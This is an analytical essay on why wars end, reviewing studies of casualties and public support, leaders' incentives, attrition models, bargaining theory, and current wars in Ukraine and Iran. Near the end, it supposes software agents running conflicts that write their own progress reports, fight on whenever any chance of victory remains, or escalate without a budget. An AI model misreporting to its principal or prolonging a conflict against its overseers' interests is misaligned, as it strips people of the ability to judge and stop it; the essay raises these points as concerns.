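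Gelpi and Feaver see the same thing in Vietnam. The History News Network reports their finding that the effect of casualties on support tripled after Tet, which the American media portrayed as a major defeat. In mid-1967, 31 per cent of people in a Harris poll named American casualties as the most disturbing feature of the war, and within a month of Tet 44 per cent did.

*Casualties and Polls*, a published reply, objects that the three phases of the Iraq war are artificial. The objection is fair, because researchers who choose where to divide a data series can influence what they find in each part.

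Sidman and Norpoth (2012), in *Fighting to win*, re-examined the two wars Mueller had studied, Korea and Vietnam. Pollsters had asked the "mistake" question in fewer than half of the months of either war, so Sidman and Norpoth added related questions and used Kalman filtering, a statistical method that can handle the remaining gaps. They then accounted for the resemblance between one month's support and the next, and for one large shock in each war, China's entry into Korea in late 1950 and the Tet offensive in Vietnam.

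In the simple version of the analysis, a tenfold rise in deaths lowered support for the Korean War by 20.5 points. Once the analysis included China's entry, the rise in deaths had no effect, while China's entry lowered support by 22.5 points. For Vietnam, the effect of a tenfold rise shrank from 9.6 points to 3.6, while Tet eventually lowered support by about 14. Support for the Vietnam War was exactly the same in November 1967, after three years of fighting and mounting deaths, as it had been in November 1964, before the large-scale American intervention. That is hard to reconcile with any theory of fatigue.

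The Korean half of this result is weaker than it looks because it rests on only 27 monthly observations. Its margin of error runs from a loss of about 27 points for each tenfold rise in deaths to a gain of 30, which easily includes Mueller's estimate of a 15.5-point loss. The Vietnam estimate is much more precise, between a loss of about 7 points and no effect, and does count against Mueller's.

Sidman and Norpoth also used two surveys that asked about the war's prospects. Just after Tet began, seven in ten of those who thought the United States was making progress in Vietnam supported the war, compared with two in ten of those who thought it was losing ground. But people may say a war is going badly because they dislike it, a possibility that Sidman and Norpoth mention and that a single survey can't rule out. For Korea, they had to use whether people sided with President Truman or with General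 MacArthur, who wanted to enlarge the war and win it. The war was backed by 70 per cent of Truman's supporters and 45 per cent of MacArthur's. This measures which strategy people preferred, and only indirectly whether they expected victory.

In terms of the endurance contest, Mueller concentrates on what a side loses by staying in, and Gelpi and his colleagues on its chance of winning the prize. Both presumably matter, but if the chance of winning matters most, then much of what people call war-weariness is a change of mind about whether the war can be won.

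### From opinion to decision

A public that has turned against a war may not want a settlement. Mueller points out that a person can think a war was a mistake and still want to escalate it. Throughout the Korean War, polls found more Americans in favour of a tougher policy than of pulling out, and the public preferred MacArthur's plan to Truman's by two to one. A sudden loss can also raise support for escalation for a while. After a bomb killed 241 American servicemen in Lebanon in 1983, support for sending more troops rose sharply, then fell back within days. President Reagan withdrew the force a few months later.

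Lorell and Kelley (1985) of RAND, an American research organisation, traced how public opinion reached President Johnson in *Casualties, Public Opinion, and Presidential Policy During the Vietnam War*. They drew on interviews with 13 senior figures of the period, including Robert McNamara and Dean Rusk. When Johnson sent large combat forces in 1965, the risk of losing public support had little or no effect on the pace of the build-up. George Ball warned that casualties would erode public support, as they had in Korea, but his colleagues largely ignored him. They thought the public saw the stakes as they did, and they never expected casualties to rise as high as they did.

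By 1967 a growing number of officials, particularly civilians in the Defense Department, saw casualties as one of the main reasons for falling support. Tet then convinced many prominent people that the public would not keep supporting the war, and in 1968 Johnson decided to stabilise the war and seek negotiations. The officials gave this account in 1982, after the war's outcome was known, so they may have made the connection seem clearer than it was. Even by their account, the warning took about three years to become policy, and American forces then fought on for almost five more.

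Elections make war-weariness reach leaders faster, but only at intervals. Johnson went into Vietnam with an estimate that gave him an even chance of essentially winning by early 1968, well before he had to face the voters. Truman's standing fell so far during the Korean War that he didn't run again in 1952. Between elections, presidents have more freedom than one might expect. In a 2005 RAND report, Larson and Savych find that the lack of majority support has not stopped presidents from starting military operations.

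### When the means run out

Germany in 1918 shows how little a tired population can achieve by itself. Food had been short for years because of the Allied blockade, and in January hundreds of thousands of workers went on strike, many of them calling for peace. The government broke the strikes. In March the army launched the largest German offensive in the west since 1914, hoping to win before American troops arrived in strength.

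The offensive used up men Germany could not replace. From August the Allies steadily pushed the German army back, while American reinforcements kept arriving. The historian Wilhelm Deist has called the German troops' behaviour in these months a covert strike, in which hundreds of thousands of men found ways to stay away from the front. It is hard to say how much of this came from fatigue and how much from knowing that the offensive had failed.

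The German high command pushed for an armistice, and an ally's collapse hastened the decision. Bulgaria signed an armistice on 29 September, which exposed Germany's southern flank and its supply of Romanian oil. On the same day Ludendorff and Hindenburg, who ran the army, told the Kaiser that Germany had to ask for an armistice at once. When an officer briefed the party leaders three days later, they were stunned, because the high command had let them believe the war was going tolerably well.

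The naval mutiny and the revolution, which people often remember as ending the war, came about a month later, when the request for an armistice had already gone out. They brought down the Kaiser and made it impossible to resume fighting if the terms proved too harsh. The generals had been able to disregard hungry civilians in January, but they could not disregard the lack of reserves at the front and the loss of an ally.

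### Why leaders fight on

Hein Goemans argues in *War and Punishment* (2000) that a leader's decision to continue a war that is probably lost depends on how the leader expects to fare after a modest defeat compared with a disastrous one.

A democratic leader who suffers a modest defeat will probably lose office but can expect no further punishment. A strongly repressive ruler can often survive a modest defeat by crushing the opposition. The leader of a partly repressive regime has made enemies by shutting people out of power but can't suppress them. That leader can expect exile, prison or death after even a modest defeat, so a disastrous one would hardly be worse for them.

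In an invented example, a leader values victory at 100, keeping office after a modest defeat at 50, a peaceful loss of office at 0, and severe punishment at −100. The leader can either settle now for a modest defeat or fight on to victory or disaster.

| | Democratic leader | Partly repressive regime | Strongly repressive regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest defeat | 0 | −100 | 50 |
| Disastrous defeat | −100 | −100 | −100 |
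| Fights on if the chance of victory is | above 50% | above zero | above 75% |

With a 10 per cent chance of victory, fighting on is worth 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 100 = −80, which is still better than the −100 that the middle leader gets by settling. Goemans's main case is Germany in the First World War. He argues that its leaders demanded more as their prospects worsened, because only large gains would have let them reward a population that might otherwise overthrow them. On this view, a weary public can prolong a war by making its leaders more afraid of ending it.

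Sarah Croco and Jessica Weeks add, in a 2016 article, that a leader's risk from defeat depends on more than the type of regime. Defeat endangers leaders mainly when they are both vulnerable to removal and culpable, meaning that they started the war or have close political ties to whoever did. A successor without such ties can settle without admitting a mistake. Eisenhower, who came from the opposing party, accepted an armistice in Korea about six months after taking office. Nixon fits the argument less well, since he also inherited a war from the other party but took four years to leave it.

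When Ludendorff demanded an armistice, he also backed a new government drawn from the parties in parliament, which then had to ask for it. He seems to have understood the value of leaving this to a successor. The politicians took the blame, and the army's leaders later claimed that the army had never lost in the field.

Ayatollah Khomeini, who had kept Iran's war with Iraq going, also ended it in 1988. Iraq had invaded in 1980, and by mid-1982 Iran had recovered most of the territory it had lost, but Khomeini chose to carry the war into Iraq. In the first half of 1988, Iraqi missiles hit Tehran, Iraqi forces retook the Faw peninsula, and the US Navy destroyed part of Iran's fleet. Volunteers for the front were becoming scarce, and oil revenue was low. In July an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and some Iranian leaders took this as a sign that the United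 States was entering the war on Iraq's side.

In July 1988, Khomeini accepted the UN's ceasefire resolution in the war with Iraq and compared doing so to drinking poison. In a letter explaining his decision to officials, which became public in 2006, he cited an assessment by Mohsen Rezaei, the commander of the Revolutionary Guards. Rezaei had written that Iran could expect no victories for five years and listed the thousands of tanks and guns and hundreds of aircraft it would need after that.

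No election or mutiny forced Khomeini to end the war with Iraq, and he was still in office when he died the following year. This is roughly what Goemans would expect of a ruler strong enough to survive a draw. Khomeini's willingness to fight doesn't seem to have declined much. His subordinates persuaded him that Iran could not win with the resources it was likely to have.

### Which links need bodies or voters

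Combat exhaustion comes from lack of sleep, fear and the loss of friends, so it disappears when programs replace soldiers, and so does the possibility of a refusal like the one in 1917. That refusal worked because the generals needed tens of thousands of people to carry out their orders, and each of them could say no. Software doesn't provide this check on a commander unless someone has built in conditions under which it will stop.

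A principal that is a democratic state still has voters, but they may have less to react to. Mueller concludes that American troops can stay in a peacekeeping mission almost indefinitely as long as nobody is killing them, and that Americans have shown little concern for foreign civilians killed in American wars. Lorell and Kelley, working for an Air Force project on unmanned weapons, recommended forces that risk few American lives, partly because such forces would give a president more freedom to intervene. A firm has no voters, but its owners can see what a dispute costs them.

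Supplies and allies limit any agent, whether or not it tires. The prospect of success also limits an agent if it revises its estimates when it gets bad news and its goal gives it a reason to stop when the odds are poor.

Somebody also still needs to report honestly on how the conflict is going, and this becomes more important as the other signals fade. A principal who sees no mutinies or coffins learns about the conflict from bills and reports. If the agent running the conflict also writes the reports, the principal is in much the same position as the German party leaders before October 1918.

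Goemans's gamble can arise without a frightened human. An agent that scores victory as 1 and every other outcome as 0 has the same incentives as the leader in the middle column of the table. It has reason to continue as long as it has any chance of winning, because a ruinous defeat scores no worse than a small one. Replacing the agent would not bring the fresh start that Eisenhower had if the new agent works towards the same goal for a principal who started the conflict and would be held responsible for losing it.

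## How much of the ending of wars does exhaustion explain?

Germany in 1918 and Iran in 1988 stopped fighting once their leaders accepted that they no longer had the means to win. Cases like these show that exhaustion can end a war, but not how often it does, because people remember them for ending that way. A more systematic approach is to look for a level of loss at which states give up.

### The search for a breaking point

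American strategy in Vietnam assumed that North Vietnam would relent once it had suffered enough. According to Mueller (1980), in *The Search for the "Breaking Point" in Vietnam*, officials expected this because North Vietnam could abandon the war in the South and still keep its own state. They also had precedents, since Communist guerrillas had given up in Greece, Malaya and the Philippines, and the Communist side in Korea had settled for roughly the prewar border.

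To see how much punishment North Vietnam took, Mueller starts from the official American count of 950,765 Communist battle deaths between 1965 and 1974. Officers had reasons to inflate that count, and a Defense Department review of captured documents suggested that it was at least 30 per cent too high. In 1969, six years before the war ended, General Giap agreed with an interviewer that he had lost half a million men. Mueller settles on 500,000 to 600,000. He divides this by a population of 20 million, made up of the North's 16 million and those of the South's 14 million who he assumes sided with it, and gets 2.5 to 3 per cent. (Dividing by everyone in both halves of the country would give 1.7 to 2 per cent.)

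He compares this with estimates by Singer and Small, who catalogued 100 international wars since 1816. Hardly any of the hundreds of participants lost as much as 2 per cent of their prewar population in battle. The table shows some that did, with Japan and the United States for comparison. The American figure for Vietnam comes from Mueller's count of 46,498 battle deaths and a population of about 195 million.

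| Belligerent | War | Battle deaths as share of population | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraguay | Chaco War, 1932–35 | 5.6% | Won |
| Soviet Union | Second World War | 4.4% | Won |
| Germany | Second World War | 4.4% | Total defeat |
| France | First World War | 3.3% | Won |
| Bolivia | Chaco War, 1932–35 | 3.2% | Lost |
| Vietnamese Communists | Vietnam War | 2.5–3% | Won |
| Germany | First World War | 2.7% | Asked for an armistice |
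| Japan | Second World War | 1.4% | Surrendered |
| United States | Vietnam War | 0.02% | Withdrew |

No level of losses separates the states that gave up from those that fought on. Germany asked for terms after losing 2.7 per cent of its population in the First World War, but fought on to 4.4 per cent in the Second. The winners' losses give only a lower bound on their limits, if they had any. The percentages also depend heavily on which population is counted. In Korea, the Communist side lost less than 0.2 per cent of the combined population of China and North Korea, but North Korea alone may have lost 6 per cent of its own.

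Mueller concedes that North Vietnam must have had a breaking point. It could have been the death of 4 or 5 per cent of the population, or something close to extermination. Some American commanders believed that the bombing of Hanoi in late 1972 had reached it, but their evidence was thin and included an American prisoner's memory of his guards' ashen faces.

In a reply printed with Mueller's article, Richard Betts argues that how much each side would endure depended on its stakes. North Vietnam was fighting to unify its own country, while the United States had a limited interest in a distant one. This explanation would be circular if the only evidence of high stakes were a willingness to suffer, but the difference in stakes was clear before the war. Ho Chi Minh predicted that the Americans would kill ten of his men for each one they lost, and would still tire first. Mueller estimates that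 11 to 13 Communists died for every American, though South Vietnamese forces killed some of them.

Betts also prefers the term "bending points". After heavy losses in the Tet offensive of 1968, the Communists avoided large battles and rebuilt their forces while American troops went home. Depletion slowed them and changed their timing, but they kept their aim.

But Vietnam is not typical. Mueller cites Steven Rosen's study of 40 international wars, in which a side that was stronger but less willing to bear losses was still favoured to win, by about 60 to 40. Very unequal wars are common enough for this to matter. Ramos-Mercado finds that in a quarter of wars, one side has at least ten times the other's expected military capacity.

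### A model that assumes the limit

An economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis has built the idea of a breaking point into a formal model. In the version that Vandenbroucke (2024), in *On the Economic Mechanics of Warfare*, presents, two countries hold stocks of weapons, R and B, and receive steady reinforcements, x and y. Each unit of B destroys b units of R per period, and each unit of R destroys r units of B:

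change in R = x − bB

change in B = y − rR

The war ends militarily when one side's stock falls to zero, or politically when one side's total casualties reach the most it will accept.

Suppose Red has 100 units and Blue has 125, their weapons are equally good, and neither side gets reinforcements. If they fight to the end, Blue wins with √(125² − 100²) = 75 units left, having lost 50. If Blue's public will accept only 40 losses, Blue gives up a war that it is winning. But if Blue commits 200 units, it wins after losing only about 27 and never reaches its limit. Vandenbroucke concludes that a government fighting an unpopular war has reason to commit more forces, though this depends on his assumption that extra troops don't give the enemy more targets. So even when the limit on casualties is fixed, one can't predict who will quit without also knowing how fast the losses will come.

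In an evenly balanced war, reinforcements replace losses exactly and neither side runs out of weapons. If each side loses 1,000 soldiers a month, a country that will accept 50,000 losses stops after 50 months, and one that will accept 200,000 stops after almost 17 years. At a given rate of loss, this limit alone determines how long the war lasts, and Vandenbroucke assumes the limit instead of estimating it. He fits his model to the Pacific War of 1941–45, and it reproduces the tonnage of ships each side lost fairly well. That supports his account of how the two sides destroyed each other's forces, but it doesn't show what level of losses would have made either side give up.

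### Stronger states fight longer wars

Biologists have a similar difficulty, since they can't observe how much an animal is willing to endure. They use the length of contests to infer how the loser decides to quit. *What Determines the Duration of War?* (Briffa, 2014) applied this method to wars between states.

The method distinguishes two ways of deciding when to quit. In mutual assessment, the weaker side compares itself with its opponent and leaves when it realises that it is weaker. This takes longer if the loser is strong and less time if the winner is strong. In self-assessment, a side ignores its opponent's strength and fights until it reaches its own limit, so contests last longer if the loser is strong. They also last somewhat longer if the winner is strong, because a strong winner can outlast even a fairly strong loser.

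| | If the loser is stronger | If the winner is stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual assessment | Longer | Shorter |
| Self-assessment | Much longer | Slightly longer |
| Briffa's wars | Longer | Longer, by at least as much |

Briffa analysed 44 wars fought between 1823 and 2003, each between two states and with a clear winner. He used five measures of each state's power at the time it entered the war: energy consumption, military personnel, total population, urban population, and a combined index of national capability. States with an advantage on any of these measures were more likely to win. Wars tended to last longer when either the winner or the loser scored higher on the combined index or had more military personnel. Total population showed a similar pattern, though the effect of the loser's population fell just short of statistical significance. Neither side's energy consumption or urban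 population had a clear effect on duration.

He concludes that wars end through attrition rather than mutual assessment. But under pure self-assessment the loser's strength should matter most, and in his results the winner's strength matters slightly more. He suggests that winners may fight on longer than they need to, perhaps to discourage the loser from fighting again. The difference is small on the combined index (test statistics of 6.6 for winners and 5.9 for losers), so it is weak evidence that the winner's strength matters more.

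The case against mutual assessment is also weaker than it looks. Some of Briffa's measures of winners, losers and the gap between them were correlated, so he tested each one separately. Strong states often fight other strong states, so a strong winner could appear to lengthen wars merely because the loser was strong too. Large states may also fight longer for unrelated reasons, such as having more territory to fight over.

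This correlation also can't distinguish fatigue from depletion. A state with a larger army takes longer to run out of soldiers even if nobody in it tires, so two tireless agents with large stocks would produce the same pattern. And Briffa left out stalemates, the wars in which one would most expect both sides to stop from exhaustion.

### Do long wars become likelier to end?

If fatigue builds up during a war, a war that has lasted three years should be more likely to end in the next month than one that has lasted three weeks, as in the endurance contest with rising costs. *The Duration of Interstate Wars, 1816–1985* (Bennett and Stam, 1996) applied hazard analysis to the historical record, estimating the chance that a war ends in a given period if it has lasted until then. It found that this chance does not depend on how long the war has already lasted. Military factors explained more of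 the difference in length between wars than the type of government did. A later article, *Revisiting predictions of war duration*, corrected errors in the reported accuracy of the 1996 model, but found that the model still predicts duration significantly better than a naive one.

This is direct evidence against the idea that wars end simply because the combatants tire, but fatigue could still play a part. Suppose there are 100 wars, of which 50 have a 20 per cent chance of ending each month and 50 have a 2 per cent chance. About 11 per cent end in the first month. After a year, most of the remaining wars are those with a 2 per cent chance, and the monthly rate has dropped to about 3.4 per cent, although no individual war has become less likely to end. A flat rate across many wars could therefore hide a rising rate within each one. Bennett and Stam reduce this problem by controlling for factors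 such as strategy and terrain, but they can't control for every difference between wars.

Slantchev (2004), in *How Initiators End Their Wars*, used 104 interstate wars from 1816 to 1991 to test the theory that wars end through learning, and found support for it. Uncertainty lengthened wars, and information that emerged during the fighting mattered more for the outcome than information available beforehand. The apparent contradiction with Briffa arises because Briffa measured strengths that both sides could have looked up before the war, while the theory concerns what they could learn only by fighting.

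Slantchev also found that states that start wars tend to do worse the longer the war lasts. That fits the learning explanation, because an attacker that was right about its chances should often win early. It would fit exhaustion equally well, if the attacker had planned for a short war and was running out of supplies. Learning and exhaustion are hard to separate in most wars, since a lost battle both destroys forces and changes expectations.

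Chan's *Explaining War Termination* (2003) covers 23 interstate wars between 1945 and 1992. It uses Boolean algebra to find which combinations of causes, each treated as present or absent, go with short wars. Chan found several such combinations, and the same factor could shorten one war and have a different effect in another, so no single cause, exhaustion included, explains all the short wars. This result is fragile because even five yes-or-no factors allow 32 combinations, more than the number of wars he studied.

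Wars that reached a quick ceasefire nearly always began with massive, intense fighting. Chan thinks this revealed each side's strength, though it would also have used up ammunition quickly.

### After a costly war

Exhaustion might also make a state less willing to fight another war for some years after the last one, an idea known as the war-weariness hypothesis. Levy and Morgan (1986), in *The War-Weariness Hypothesis*, tested it on wars between the great powers from 1500 to 1975. They found that fighting one such war did not make a power less likely to enter another, and that the seriousness of the first war made no difference. The gaps between wars followed an exponential distribution, as one would expect if the chance of a new war were the same every year, however recently the last one had ended.

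This is evidence against lasting weariness, but two opposite effects could also have cancelled out. A terrible war may make people reluctant to fight but also give them new grievances. Long argues in *Time Present and Time Past* that a history of armed conflict between two states makes their later wars longer, because people at home want victory more and will accept fewer kinds of settlement. Levy and Morgan's test would also miss any weariness that helped to end a war but faded before the next crisis.

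### Ukraine after nearly five years

The war in Ukraine, which will have lasted five years in February 2027, has killed hundreds of thousands of soldiers without producing a settlement. Mediazona's *Leaked Rosstat data reveals 500,000 Russian war dead* (2026) uses records that hackers took from Russia's statistics agency, which show at least 490,000 registered deaths of Russian soldiers by the end of September 2026. Including the missing raises the estimate to around 700,000. Meduza's *At least 720,000 Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine by fall 2026* (2026), which reports on the same joint analysis, gives a total of at least 720,000.

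Russia, with a population of about 145 million, has lost between 0.3 and 0.5 per cent of its people in this way. That is at least as large a share as the United States lost in the Second World War, but at most about a third of Japan's. Ukraine had about 41 million people before the invasion, so the same number of deaths would be three and a half times as large a share of its population.

The front has moved little in return. In May 2026 Putin said of the war, "I think that the matter is coming to an end." *Map shows how Ukraine war shifted* (Cole, 2026) compares maps from May and November and finds only slow changes, with Russia losing more ground than it gained in September and October. Russian losses, presumably wounded as well as dead, reached a record 54,000 in October. An analyst's newsletter, *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn* (Jomini of the West, 2026), reports that Russia has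 not lowered its demands, even though its autumn offensive in the Donbas, the eastern region at the centre of the fighting, has very likely stalled at what Clausewitz called the culminating point.

The two sides met in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November for their first talks since February. They agreed on a large prisoner exchange but not on territory. European, Ukrainian and American officials met online on 4 December to prepare for another round, but Fenbert (2026) reports in *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* that no date had been set. Talks that don't lead to peace have become more common. Ramos-Mercado estimates that wars have been 29 per cent less likely to end after negotiations since 1914 than they were before that year.

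Ukraine has offered to stop along the present front line, without recognising Russia's annexations. Russia insists on also getting the part of the Donbas that it has failed to capture. President Zelensky puts this land at 6,000 square kilometres, about 1 per cent of Ukraine, and warns that Russia would lose a million troops taking it (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine's president is ready to freeze the war where it stands*). Zelensky has an interest in making the losses sound high, but even a fraction of them would still imply, in Fearon's model, a wide range of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting on.

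One explanation is that the person who decides whether to keep fighting suffers least from the war. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Putin plans to continue war against Ukraine until at least spring 2027* (2026), which summarises reporting by the New York Times, describes one allied intelligence service's view that Putin needs to declare victory to stay in power. Other sources told the newspaper that the war helps him suppress criticism. If so, losses that are ruinous for Russia may do Putin little harm, and peace may look dangerous to him. This is plausible, but it rests on anonymous assessments, and the intelligence services disagree about his motives. It also fits awkwardly with Goemans's theory, in which a strongly repressive ruler can usually survive a modest defeat.

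A commitment problem could block a deal even if both leaders felt all the harm the war does. Russia demands land that includes the "Fortress Belt", a group of heavily defended cities. Giving it up would leave Ukraine weaker if Russia attacked again, so Ukraine wants security guarantees first. But Russia opposes the presence of European security forces, and *Ukraine Is Ready for a Front-Line Ceasefire* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) names this as a major obstacle alongside territory. Russia also reportedly wants Ukraine to promise never to join NATO, but a later Ukrainian government could break that promise.

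There is some evidence that Ukraine cares about enforcement as well as land. On 14 November the United States asked whether Ukraine would leave the Donbas in return for NATO membership. The New Voice of Ukraine reports that Zelensky was ready to put this to public debate if Ukraine's partners confirmed a package of guarantees. This is far from an agreement, and it doesn't show that any guarantee would satisfy Russia.

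Finally, each side may be waiting for the other to tire. In September, The New Voice of Ukraine's *Europe, U.S., Ukraine accept war will continue into 2027* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Russia planned to intensify its strikes on Ukraine's energy supply over the winter, to make life unbearable for civilians and test the allies' resolve. According to one source, Putin was counting on a stronger position by spring. Some European officials also suspect that he hopes support for Ukraine will split after European elections in 2027. Ukraine's supporters can also cite Russia's strained economy and trouble finding soldiers as reasons to hold out.

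If this is right, fatigue is prolonging the war, because each side has a reason to continue while the other might tire first. Unlike the other two explanations, this one gives a rough date for when that should change. If Ukraine gets through the winter and its allies hold together after the elections, Russia should have less reason to wait. If its demands stay the same then, Putin's own position or the lack of a trustworthy agreement would become a better explanation. Exhaustion may still end this war, but so far the war shows only that a state can absorb very heavy losses for years without settling.

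### The US–Iran ceasefire

The war between the United States and Iran began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. It reached a ceasefire in April, before war-weariness had much time to develop.

The ceasefire has not become a settlement. In June the two governments signed a memorandum aimed at ending the war, and around then they also had to agree to halt a round of tit-for-tat attacks, according to RFE/RL's *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Official Says*. They had 60 days, which could be extended, to agree on limits to Iran's nuclear programme and the lifting of American sanctions. A senior Iranian official later said they were not discussing an extension, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Ceasefire extension is not in the cards for US-Iran talks, official says*. By November, Vice President Vance was seeking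 a new ceasefire.

Domestic politics may be restraining the American side. After his party did badly in the midterm elections, President Trump said that renewed attacks were "highly unlikely" if Iran made progress in talks, according to *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026). The timing suggests a connection, but he did not say that the elections had changed his mind. In early December, ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) described stalled talks, continuing strikes and an American naval blockade, with less intense fighting than in the first weeks of the war. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said "There is no trust," a reason that has little to do with fatigue.

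## What changes in the theory when the parties do not tire?

Removing fatigue from the endurance contest changes little by itself. Each side's expected loss was 50 whether its daily cost rose over time or stayed level, though very long contests were more common when it stayed level. But agents that don't tire also tend to be cheap to run, and their designers can make them very patient. In theory, low costs and patience matter more than the absence of fatigue. These properties are separate. For example, a tireless agent acting for a firm that will run out of cash next month ought to be in a hurry.

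### Lower costs, longer contests

With a prize of 100 and a daily cost of 1, the contest lasted 50 days on average. Suppose software replaces the people running it and the daily cost falls to 0.1. Each side now has a 0.1 per cent chance of quitting each day, so the average contest lasts 500 days. Each side's expected total cost is still 50, because 500 days at 0.1 a day cost as much as 50 days at 1. The two sides are no worse off than before, but anyone else who needs the dispute to end, such as the customers of two firms or the people living near a front line, has to wait ten times as long.

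If continuing the conflict does not harm either side, neither has a reason to leave. This is true even in the lopsided solutions, in which one side quits on the first day because it is certain its rival will stay. That side would now be no worse off if it stayed too.

*Rationality and Escalation in Infinite Extensive Games* (Lescanne, 2011) analyzes the dollar auction, in which two people bid for a dollar and both the winner and the loser pay what they bid. If the bidders have limited funds, they can reason backwards from the last affordable bid, and neither should start. Without a limit, there is no last bid to reason from. Lescanne uses proof-checking software to show that endless bidding can then be rational, because each bidder can always expect the other to stop. An agent whose instructions don't mention a budget may act as if its funds were unlimited, even though nobody's are.

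Patience also lengthens these contests. In the model that Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, presents, two states would both gain from a treaty, but each holds out for the version it prefers. One version gives the first state a share x of the benefits, and the other gives it a smaller share y. While they have no treaty, the states lose c1 and c2 a year, and both discount the future at rate r. If neither gives in at the start, the average delay is

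(x − y) / (r × (1 + c1 + c2 − (x − y))).

If the shares are 0.7 and 0.3 and the losses are 0.1 each, the average delay is 0.5/r, which is five years if the states discount the future at 10 per cent a year and fifty years at 1 per cent. A patient state minds waiting less, and it also gains more from the better treaty because it gives more weight to the later years.

Political scientists had usually argued that a long horizon helps states to cooperate, because the threat of future retaliation keeps a treaty in force. Fearon accepts this but points out that the same long horizon makes states bargain harder over the terms. He gets the same result when each state knows only its own losses from having no treaty. States with low losses prove it by holding out longer. When waiting does less harm, they must wait longer to prove the same thing.

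Fearon's states can't compromise because they have only two treaties to choose from. *Costly Bargaining as a War of Attrition* (Karagözoğlu and Rachmilevitch, 2018) models two players who can divide a prize in any proportion. Each must pay a fixed amount every round to stay in, and neither can see whether the other has paid. If one player stops paying, the other gets the whole prize. When the payment is small enough and the players are patient enough, every equilibrium in which they use the same strategy is a war of attrition, even though they could compromise.

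### Less room to disagree about the odds

Small losses from fighting also make it harder to settle when the two sides judge their chances differently. Suppose A thinks it has a 0.6 chance of winning, while B thinks A's chance is 0.5. If war would destroy 0.10 of the disputed value for A and 0.15 for B, A will accept any share above 0.50 and B will let A have up to 0.65, so they can agree. If the losses fall to 0.01 each, A wants at least 0.59 and B offers at most 0.51, so there is no deal that both prefer to fighting.

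A bargaining range exists only if the two sides' combined costs are greater than the gap between their estimates. In this example the gap is 0.10, so a range exists when the costs are 0.25 but not when they are 0.02. If the sides learn from fighting, as in Slantchev's account, those with costs of 0.02 have to continue until their estimates are less than 0.02 apart. Sides with lower costs therefore need to learn more from fighting before they can stop.

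How far this applies to a real war depends on how much of its cost came from human suffering before machines replaced the soldiers. A war between machines still wrecks ports and power stations. If replacing soldiers reduced the combined costs only from 0.25 to 0.20, the deal in the example would survive.

### When patient parties agree at once

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) analyses the best-known model of bargaining, which gives a much more hopeful answer. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a prize. If one refuses, a round passes and that player makes the next proposal. Each player has a discount factor, d1 or d2, which is the fraction of its value that a payoff keeps if it arrives one round later.

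A proposer has to offer the other player only as much as that player could get by refusing and proposing a round later. Let x be the share that player 1 keeps when it proposes, and y the share that player 2 keeps when it proposes. Player 1 then has to leave d2 × y for player 2, so x = 1 − d2 × y. By the same reasoning, y = 1 − d1 × x. Solving the two equations gives the first proposer's share:

x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1 × d2).

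If both players have a discount factor of 0.90, the first proposer gets 53 per cent. If both have 0.99, it gets just over 50 per cent. They agree on the first proposal in both cases, and greater patience removes most of the advantage of going first. So if two tireless agents know everything about each other, patience alone gives them no reason to delay. The usual explanation for delay is private information or a commitment problem.

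This conclusion assumes that only time passes between offers. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) let the players act against each other in the rounds without agreement, as enemies do in a war. If the players are patient enough, some solutions involve delay even though both know everything. The length of the delay depends on the payoffs from the actions they can take against each other, and further patience doesn't change it.

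Private information makes the theory's answer less clear. According to the Coase conjecture, bargainers who don't know each other's position still agree almost at once when delay does them very little harm. This is the opposite of what happens in a war of attrition. Fearon notes that the conjecture holds under fairly restrictive conditions: one side makes all the offers, only the other has private information, and both know that a deal would benefit them. When both sides can make offers, some solutions fit the conjecture, but in others the delay grows without limit as the parties become more patient.

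Patience may prevent a war even when it doesn't prevent delay. In many earlier models, a state that received a poor offer could only accept it or attack. The model in *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?* (Leventoğlu and Tarar, 2008) also lets the state make a counter-offer. A state that cares little about the future won't wait for a better deal, so it attacks when the first offer is too low. If the state is at least moderately patient, there is also a peaceful solution, in which it makes a counter-offer and the other side accepts. Leventoğlu and Tarar give the example of the Agadir crisis of 1911, when Germany first demanded the whole of the French Congo and settled for much less after several rounds of offers. They think the peaceful solution is more plausible than the one that leads to war when both exist, which is a point in favour of patient agents.

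The opposite can happen when the balance of power is changing. Tingley finds that a side expecting to become weaker has more reason to fight now if it cares more about the future. In the earlier example of a commitment problem, fighting is worth 0.25 of the prize to B this year and less than nothing next year. A can offer at most all of this year's benefits, because next year it will be able to take everything. For a player with discount factor d, one year's benefits are worth 1 − d of the prize held forever. If B's discount factor is 0.70, the offer is worth 0.30 and B accepts. If it is 0.90, the offer is worth 0.10 and B attacks.

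A willingness to keep talking can also look suspicious. *The Politics of Delay in Crisis Negotiations* (Dong, 2025) points out that states often stall talks while they build up arms or look for allies. Their opponents can't always tell deliberate stalling from an unavoidable delay, and may attack to be safe. An agent that is content to negotiate for years could provoke the same fear, even if its principal isn't arming.

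### A patient agent and an impatient human

Suppose each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by 1 per cent for an agent and 10 per cent for a human, so their discount factors are 0.99 and 0.90. If the agent makes the first offer, Rubinstein's formula gives it (1 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.99 × 0.90) = 0.10 / 0.109, or about 92 per cent. The human accepts the remaining 8 per cent because refusing would bring about 9 per cent a round later, which is worth 8 per cent now. If the human makes the first offer, the agent still gets 91 per cent, because its advantage comes mainly from losing less value to delay.

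A constant discount factor represents impatience, while fatigue would make the factor fall as the talks went on. If both sides knew that the human's factor would drop to 0.80 after a few rounds, the human would have to accept even less at the start. Fatigue can therefore affect the terms of a deal reached before anyone is tired.

The outcome is even more lopsided if each round has a fixed cost and the players don't discount the future. Rubinstein shows that a first proposer with the lower cost gets everything, while one with the higher cost gets only a share equal to the other player's cost per round. An agent that loses 0.01 of the prize per round would take all of it from a human who loses 0.02, or 99 per cent if the human went first. The player with the lower cost has this advantage however small the difference in costs is.

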